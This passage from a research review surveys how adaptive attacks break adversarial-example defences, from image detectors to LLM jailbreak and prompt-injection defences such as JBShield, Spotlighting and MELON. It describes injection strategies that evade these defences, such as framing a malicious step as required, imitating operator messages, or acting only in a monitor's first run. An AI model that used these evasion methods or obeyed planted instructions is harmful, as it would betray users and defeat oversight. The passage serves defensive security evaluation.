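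Dropout did best overall. It raised the distortion about fivefold on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner call it the only defence of the ten that they did not completely break. They also say it required the largest distortion of any, but their own figure for the density detector on MNIST is higher. They think dropout works because the attacker can't predict which units will be off and so has to find images that fool many slightly different networks. That is about as hard as attacking a network without knowing its parameters. Even so, a distortion of 1.1 on a CIFAR-10 image is only about five brightness levels out of 255 per value, which is too small to see.

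An increase in distortion also depends on what the defence is compared with. Bhagoji and colleagues' defence feeds the classifier only the first few principal components of each image. With 25 components, it made one simple type of network almost three times harder to attack. But an undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images, was even harder to attack and more accurate.

### Adding weak detectors together

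If each detector catches some attacks, several together might catch them all. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested this idea on two defences designed as combinations and one they assembled themselves.

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if they differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy on MNIST against two simple, static attacks. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues got past it on every image they tried. The mean distortion was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an undefended classifier and 3.86 for colour reduction alone. They call this distortion very small, which seems harsh on the defence, since Carlini and Wagner thought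 that changes of 3.81 were becoming visible on the same kind of image.

On CIFAR-10 the combination did much worse. The attack needed a distortion of 0.60, and the disagreement between the three copies was on average lower for the adversarial images than for the originals. The attack on colour reduction alone had needed a larger distortion, 0.95, which is strange because an image that passes the combined detector should usually fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The attack on the single component was therefore probably poor.

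The second combination paired a general classifier with specialists trained on commonly confused classes. Fooling it took only 6% more distortion than fooling a single classifier at similar confidence.

He and colleagues built their own combination of Gong's and Metzen's detectors with Feinman's density detector, and flagged an image if any of the three did. To attack it, they only had to put the highest of the three detector scores into Carlini and Wagner's merged function and run the search as before. On CIFAR-10, mean distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see.

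The combination added so little partly because its detectors often missed the same images. Images built to beat only Metzen's detector also got past Gong's 51% of the time and the density detector 92% of the time. Images built to beat the density detector, the weakest of the three, got past the other two only about a fifth of the time. Combining detectors therefore makes the attacker's job harder, but by much less than it would if each detector missed different images.

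### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier than correct classification, at least if we ignore computing time. Many researchers had thought it was easier.

A system with a detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr converts any such system into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier handles a possibly altered image $\hat x$ as follows.

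1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker made $\hat x$ by changing $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range and the system accepts it. It may find some other image $x'$ instead, but then

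$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is within the distance at which the original system is robust, and any label that the system gives it is correct. Error-correcting codes work in the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Searching all nearby images makes this classifier far too slow to use. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and as far as anyone knew, extra computing time alone did not make classifiers much more robust. A claim about a detector at distance $\epsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at $\epsilon/2$, where a long record shows what is achievable.

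Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For detectors with separate error rates, he subtracted the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which gives a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy their designers were claiming. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector amounted to 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, while the best classifier then available reached 30% at half that distance. For the nearest-neighbour detector that Lu and colleagues fooled with high-confidence examples, the claim amounted to 99% on MNIST, against 72% for the best classifier. Twelve of the 14 claims implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and none of the designers had mentioned such a breakthrough.

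Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr read their results as claims about every attack within the stated distance. His argument doesn't apply to someone who claims only to catch unaware attackers. But some of the suspicious claims rested on adaptive attacks. One group reported that its MNIST detector held up when an attacker could move an image by 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that distance could often substitute the other digit, so the adaptive attack must have been weak.

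The check can't prove that a detector is broken, since its designers may have made a breakthrough, and passing it isn't evidence that a detector works. It also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to some limits on attackers, such as a maximum size for a sticker placed on an image. Still, the predicted relationship appears among defences with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10, where the best detector had 37% robust accuracy at a maximum pixel change of 8/255 and the best classifier had 39% at 4/255.

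### A recent image detector with a secret

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for adversarial images that rounds each pixel value to a prime number just above or just below it, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. The detector then compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in a network's feature space. An attack has to move the image in feature space to change its label, but it usually moves the rounded version much less, so the detector looks for a mismatch between the two sets of neighbours.

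On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished clean from adversarial images with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 fixed attacks and 85.7% for the other, a blur. When Kaul and colleagues tried two attacks designed to minimise the mismatch, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three sets of images. They call these attacks white-box, although the attacker knows the design but not the secret bits. The bits could be a legitimate secret in Kerckhoffs's sense if the defender can replace them and queries don't reveal them.

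This is a much smaller drop than for the detectors of 2017, but so far only the designers have attacked it. Their theorems don't rule out a stronger attack, because the lower bound on the mismatch is above zero only if an altered image's neighbours in feature space are split by a wide enough gap, and an informed attacker can look for images where the gap is small.

### JBShield and its replacement

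Tramèr's equivalence concerns classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. For language models, which can give many acceptable answers to the same input, detection may be the harder problem. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that, for some generative tasks, recognising adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to answer them properly.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, find another difference. For every classification task that a model can learn, they prove that one of two things exists. One is a single attack, prepared without seeing any model, that fools every defender with roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power. The other is a published defence, which may flag inputs, that withstands every attacker at the same disadvantage. Under cryptographic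 assumptions, they construct a generative task that has neither when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller. (The guarantees are weak. In one of their examples, the defence need only flag attacks at a rate that differs from its usual rate by 0.001.)

JBShield detects jailbreaks by reading a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. It learns one pattern for toxic content and another for jailbreak attempts from sample prompts, and flags a prompt only if the scores for both are high. *JBShield* (2025) tests informed attackers by adapting three existing attacks to target the two scores, and reports average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%.

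Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found a better informed attack. Because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, an attacker has to lower only one. Their attack searches for text to add to a harmful request that lowers the toxic score and also weakens the model's tendency to refuse. It left the jailbreak score high on every prompt. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it succeeded up to 53.4% of the time in the main tests. With JBShield's second component also running, which alters the activations to steer the model back towards safe answers, the rate was up to 30.7%. When Derya and Sunar refitted JBShield with different numbers of sample prompts, the attack on the detector alone succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

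The 53.4% success rate counts only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate, so the attack worked on 47 requests. A simpler attack that lowered the toxic score and ignored refusal succeeded on 50% of 94 requests, also 47. One that weakened refusal and ignored the detector succeeded on 6 requests. By these counts, nearly all of the gain came from targeting the detector, although Derya and Sunar argue that a good attack needs to target both the detector and refusal.

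They then designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and at the last five tokens (pieces of text) of the prompt. It flags a prompt if these 15 measurements look different from those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful requests. Setting it up requires no examples of jailbreaks.

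RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had collected from their attacks on JBShield, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. At 1%, the rate Carlini and Wagner ask for, it caught 81%. These prompts were optimised against JBShield, so for RTV this was a static test. Derya and Sunar also ran two attacks with full knowledge of RTV, on 100 requests each. These succeeded 4% and 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

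That is a real increase in the work an attacker must do, and Derya and Sunar deserve credit for attacking their own defence. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the attacker's aims: weakening refusal should push the measurements away from the values typical of harmless requests. Their formulas don't support this. Harmless requests have mostly positive measurements, and the attack's objective, as printed, rewards positive ones, so the two aims don't conflict at the layer in question. Unless there is a misprint, something else made the search hard, and a better search might get further.

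They tested only one model, and RTV was weak against some older attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In one of these, PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a request in natural language until another model complies. RTV caught 29 of 50 PAIR prompts (58%), compared with 77% for JBShield. An informed attacker can also use PAIR, so if the prompts RTV missed draw harmful answers from the model, its exposure to such an attacker could be well above 7%.

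## Why a weaker attacker sometimes does better than a stronger one

An attacker who has a network's parameters can do everything an attacker without them can. Yet in published experiments, black-box attacks sometimes do much better than white-box ones. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, attacked an MNIST digit classifier with changes of up to 2.5 in Euclidean length. A white-box attack that restarted from 100 random points for each image left a robust accuracy of 36.0%. Their own black-box attack, which used only the network's scores and ran once, left 2.4%.

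The white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common way to look for adversarial examples. It repeats the recipe behind the altered panda in small steps:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k+\alpha\,g_k\big).$$

Here $g_k$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the current image $x_k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step takes the image too far from the original, Proj moves it back to the nearest permitted image.

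Square Attack uses no gradients. It repeatedly alters the image in a randomly placed square and checks the model's scores. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the best wrong label has shrunk, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

This result doesn't change the ranking of attackers, because an attacker who has the parameters can also run Square Attack. The experiment compared two attacks, not two attackers, and PGD was a poor choice for this network. PGD left 69.2% with one starting point and 51.3% with ten, so it was often getting stuck. Black-box access doesn't explain Square Attack's success either, since three other black-box attacks left between 32.4% and 94.9%.

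### Measured risk and true risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) named the gap between the loss an attack achieves and the highest loss possible under the threat model in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Let $m_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss and $L(\theta)$ the adversarial risk, which is the average loss on the worst permitted version of each input.

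An evaluator runs some attack $f$ instead, which returns one altered input each time. The result is the surrogate risk,

$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y\big)\Big],$$

and the model's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

Obscurity can't be negative, because no attack can find an input worse than the worst permitted one. In ordinary testing, accuracy on a random sample of images may be a little too high or too low, but a weak attack always makes a model look safer than it is, and testing on more images doesn't correct this.

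$L(\theta)$ usually cannot be computed, so the exact obscurity is also unknown, but a better attack gives a lower bound on it. If a model has 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, its obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points.

Uesato and colleagues looked for such attacks on five defences. Where gradients were unavailable or useless, they used a method called SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss $J$ from outside. It draws a random pattern $v$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, one for each pixel value, and computes

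$$g=\frac{J(x+\delta v)-J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v,$$

then averages $g$ over many patterns. Because $\delta$ is an actual distance, the estimate can register changes in the loss that the gradient at $x$ misses.

The table gives the accuracies they measured, first with the kind of attack used in earlier evaluations and then with their own attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet.

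| Defence | Images | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under stronger attack | Obscurity to earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Under 10% | Over 65 points |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Under 47% | Over 0 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Under 1% | Over 35 points |
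| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | 75 points |

PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more probable according to a model of natural images, then classifies the result. Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. PixelDefend did 28 points better than adversarial training under the earlier attacks, but about 37 points worse under the stronger ones.

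*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a different attack that reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, so the defense's failure doesn't seem to be due to one laboratory's copy of it. Against adversarial training, SPSA was less effective than PGD and left accuracy at 51%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so combining the two attacks would have lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

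The image model inside PixelDefend can also serve as a detector that flags improbable images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 99.7% of the images from an attack that was not designed to evade it. When Uesato and colleagues added the image's probability to the attack's objective, the detector caught none.

### How a network can hide its own weaknesses

Gradient masking is easy to produce. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suggest taking an undefended network and rounding its final scores very finely. The labels hardly change, so nearly all the same images still fool it. But the scores now change in tiny steps, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere and a simple gradient attack has nothing to follow. An attacker who compares the scores of two slightly different images can still tell which way the scores move.

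Masking can also arise unintentionally. Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a single-step attack, which moves the image once along the gradient towards the label the network considers least likely. Under this attack, the original network misclassified 69.6% of images and the trained one only 26.6%, not far above its 22.0% error rate on unaltered images. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) then tested the trained network against other attacks, all of which could change each pixel value by up to 16/256.

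| Attack on the trained network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One step along its own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step along the gradient of another network (four tried) | 35.2% to 36.3% |
| The most successful of 20 transferred attacks | 40.8% |
| Two steps along its own gradient | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one step along its own gradient | 64.8% |

Gradients from other networks did more damage than the network's own. An attacker needs those other networks to compute the gradients, but anyone can download such networks. The attacks in the last two rows each take two steps. They did better when the first step was random than when it followed the gradient, so the gradient close to a natural image was worse than a random direction.

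Adversarial training makes the loss small on the images the attack produces. A network can achieve this by classifying all nearby images correctly, or by having a gradient that leads the attack to harmless ones. Images made from the trained network's gradient were also poor at fooling other networks, which is evidence for the second explanation. They made the original Inception v3 err 36.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% and 43.8% for images made from two undefended networks of other designs. The trained network's gradient was also larger on average than the original's, so the loss had not become flat.

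Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist black-box attackers as well. It resisted single-step attacks, and the multi-step attacks that still beat it did not transfer reliably between networks. But withstanding one white-box attack does not make a network secure against a white-box attacker, who can use others.

### Warning signs in the order of results

*Obfuscated Gradients* defines obfuscated gradients as gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, which stays the same until the value crosses the next threshold. Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time, such as resizing each image by a random amount. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations,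 in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large on the way back to the image.

An attacker can get around each of these problems. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence as it is but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This works because a roughly correct direction is good enough over many steps. For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over many random draws, much as Carlini and Wagner did against the dropout detector. Random resizing's designers had called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. For long computations that clean up the image, the attacker can limit the search to images that the clean-up would leave unchanged, which avoids computing a gradient through it.

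An evaluator can often spot masking before finding a better attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs, each of which violates the ranking in a way that would not happen if the attacks were working well.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many small steps can go wherever one step can |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker can run the black-box attack |
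| An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails | It could replace the image with one of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | The gradient attack has more information to guide it |
| A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate | Every small change is still permitted |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. With adversarial training added, its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% under images transferred from another network. An attack using the smooth approximation reduced its accuracy to 30%, while a network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the network less robust, apparently because the attack used in training was too weak to improve robustness much.

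Such failures still turn up in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-learning systems that read votes, tested the ResNet-20 network with attacks that could change every pixel completely. One many-step attack still left 16% accuracy, though the true figure should be zero. An evaluation can have all its results in the right order and still overstate robustness in every one, so a lack of warning signs doesn't prove that an attack is good.

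The case study behind the five signs covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing the accuracy of each defence on its own to between 0% and 9%. They only partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, an easy dataset of digits. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks failed to disprove either one's claims.

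### Taking the worst result for each image

Evaluators usually run several attacks that work differently and score the results image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, because nobody knows in advance which attack a defence will obstruct. Averages over attacks can be misleading. The denoising network in Uesato and colleagues' table won a 2017 competition in which attackers did not know which defence they faced. Its average accuracy was 95.3%, but according to Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, some of the submitted attacks reduced its accuracy to as low as 11.8%.

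Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this remedy into a standard package called AutoAttack. Its four attacks use the same settings for every defence. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and a third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein included it because it uses no gradients, so gradient masking that defeats the other three may not affect it.

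The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they maximise. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If $z_i$ is the score for label $i$, the gradient is

$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network is so confident that a computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, every term is zero and the attack can't move. A designer could cause this by multiplying all the scores by 1,000, which wouldn't change a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

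$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network with a normal accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy version left 79.7%, which made the network look almost invulnerable. The other version, using a variant of this loss that aims for particular wrong labels, left 41.2%.

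Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for the other it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, was enough on its own to find a lower accuracy than reported for 17 models. On all nine MNIST models, it did at least as well as each of the three white-box attacks.

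These drops changed the ranking of defences again. The two highest claimed accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255, were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.5% and 26.9%. A plain adversarially trained network fell only from a claimed 47.0% to 44.0%, which placed it above both.

AutoAttack became the default test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. But its results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, like those of any other attack. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews later work, including an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets a kind of masking in which one part of the loss outweighs the rest. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training,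 masks gradients under some training settings. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model (the technology behind many image generators) collapsed once researchers computed their gradients correctly.

Other recent papers criticize how the tests are run. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) object to unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and offer a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes robustness results as particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluation is even harder for language models, where people writing prompts by hand often outperform automated attacks.

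A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a recent example of masking. It combines predictions from several layers of a network, which processes noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking and used standard adaptive techniques to cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. An earlier version of their report had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's threat model permits. The figures here come from the corrected version.

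Adversarial training has lasted better than the alternatives. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it is still robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that researchers tested almost none of their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and brought every one well below its claimed performance. They needed no new techniques, and call the fault in the original evaluations "methodological rather than technical".

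One of the 13, "The Odds are Odd", is a detector that adds random noise $\delta$ to an image and sees how the scores react. Write $m_i(x)=z_y(x)-z_i(x)$ for the predicted label's lead over label $i$. The detector flags the image if, for any $i$, the noise reduces this lead too much on average:

$$m_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big]>\tau_i.$$

Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the wrong label only a slim lead, which noise often reverses. PGD keeps increasing the lead until it is enormous, so noise can reduce it by a large amount. The designers tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD over the noise. This made the wrong label survive the noise but left its initial lead abnormally large, so the attack's success rate stayed low.

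The successful attack aims for an ordinary lead. It picks a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that its scores look like those of a normal image. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Against this attack it was 17%, and when the search also averaged over the noise it was 0%, with the classifier wrong every time. Both the designers' attack and the final one were adaptive and white-box, and both averaged over the noise. They differed in what they tried to achieve.

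Another defence combined several networks, four loss terms, random sampling and a detector. Its designers attacked all these parts at once and failed, even when they allowed changes of half the brightness range on MNIST. Changes that large can turn any digit into the same flat grey square, so no classifier should withstand them, and the failure they reported suggested a problem with their attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the four terms had much influence on the scores. They targeted that term, then matched the scores of natural images to evade the detector, and cut accuracy to 1% on CIFAR-10.

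The k-Winners-Take-All defence is an especially hard test for a standard package of attacks. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. Its designers hid the gradient on purpose and claimed about 50% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Croce and Hein report that FAB failed on every image, while accuracy was 40.0% and 32.3% under the two versions of PGD, 20.4% under Square Attack, and 18.5% under all four attacks together, which make up AutoAttack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope from 20,000 small random changes at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack had shown that the defence was much weaker than claimed, but still greatly overestimated its accuracy.

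The attackers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so it is hard to infer how many published defences would fail. They reported on every defence they selected, and all but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked (the other didn't reply). The results do show that a peer-reviewed adaptive evaluation can be badly wrong, and that this happened with many kinds of defence.

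Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. AI agents may be changing that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those with their original research code. Another broke 54% and 21%. These agents used models from early 2025 that are now well out of date, so today's agents can probably do considerably better.

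"White-box" or "adaptive" in a paper describes what the evaluators allowed themselves to use, not how well they used it, and sometimes it isn't accurate even about what they used. The denoising network's "white-box" test used adversarial images built against the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser is also a neural network, so the evaluators could have run PGD through both together. When Uesato and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. The details of an evaluation are usually more informative than its label. For example, k-Winners-Take-All was built to make gradients useless, but its designers ran their white-box attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted them.

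## Language-model defences tested with fixed prompts and then with adapted attacks

Adaptive testing was normal for image defences by 2020, but researchers largely dropped it when they turned to language models. Nasr and colleagues found that tests of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections mostly used a fixed list of old attack prompts, a generic attack program with a small budget, or both. In October 2025 they published attacks adapted to each of 12 of these defences. Most of the designers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

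### Twelve defences of four kinds

Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks.

Another three defences retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections.

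Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that screen text separately from the main model. The first three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google doesn't publish Model Armor's design.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the suspect text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent calls the same tools in both runs, the material it read must have prompted the calls, so MELON raises an alarm.

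### One search loop, run four ways

All the attacks repeat four steps. They propose candidate texts, score them against the defended system, select the best, and use the results to update how they propose more. The attacks differ in who or what proposes the texts, and in how much access to the system this requires.

The gradient attack needs white-box access. It computes which changes to the model's internal representation of each token would help the attack most, then swaps in real tokens that approximate those changes.

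In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate attack, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training then adjusts the attacking model's parameters to make successful attacks more likely. The attacking model also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The scores depend on the probabilities that the target assigns to certain words, so the attack needs access to those probabilities as well as the target's final text.

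The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, which one language model rewrites and another rates from 1 to 10. The attack has access to the agent's outputs and, if there is a detector, the detector's confidence score. It stops after 800 queries.

The fourth method was a contest for human attackers. Nasr and colleagues used search and human attackers against the eight defences they tested on AI agents, and reinforcement learning against the other four. They ran the gradient attack only on RPO.

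### Success rates before and after adaptation

The agent tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools such as email while reading material that contains planted instructions. The static attack was one of AgentDojo's standard templates. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Tasks the agent completes |
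|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The study's best-known result is that success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from about 1% to above 95%. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a different model, MetaSecAlign, which had already been trained to resist injections. With no other defence, the static attack succeeded 5% of the time on that model. Adding Spotlighting cut this to 1%, but the search attack succeeded 99% of the time with Spotlighting and 96% without it.

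The static attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with any of the defences or with none, although the search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model. A defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly in a static test on this model.

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Attacks trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adapted attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

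Many of the successful injections presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's task. This may be why Prompt Sandwiching helped so little, since reminding the agent of the user's task also gives it a reason to take the step. Other attacks imitated messages from the system's operator or redefined the terms of the task. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those the search found.

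Attacks on MELON give an idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any description of MELON. With full details, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Even without the description, the attack tried its candidates on the defended system and observed the results, so it was adaptive rather than zero-knowledge.

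### People with a text box

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They typed prompt injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell entrants that a defence might be running. Participants still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

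The search attack was also tested on 29 of the contest's scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded. The participants were near the bottom of the hierarchy in terms of knowledge, since they had no access to the model's parameters or numerical scores and nobody had told them about the defence.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because it matches as many as several hundred people against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The success rate per submission isn't a better measure. In 17 of the 30 pairings of a model with a defence, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. A filter can't make an injection more persuasive, so some of the difference must come from who took part and how much they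 had practised.

Nasr and colleagues also say that expert humans routinely beat automated attacks, including those that use gradients. One reason is that text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates and still have a valid image, but changing text means replacing whole tokens, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. The standard gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise about 20 tokens. A person can write a paragraph that gives the model a plausible reason to comply, and can see from a refusal which part of the argument failed.

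However, the study never compared human attackers directly with the gradient attack. It used the gradient attack only on RPO, a defence that the human contest didn't include. Against RPO, the gradient attack did almost as well as reinforcement learning (96% compared with 98%).

None of this overturns the ranking of attackers by access, because someone with a model's parameters can also write prompts by hand. But an evaluator who uses the parameters only to run a gradient attack may learn less about what a white-box attacker could do than one who spends a week writing prompts.

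### How far the results reach

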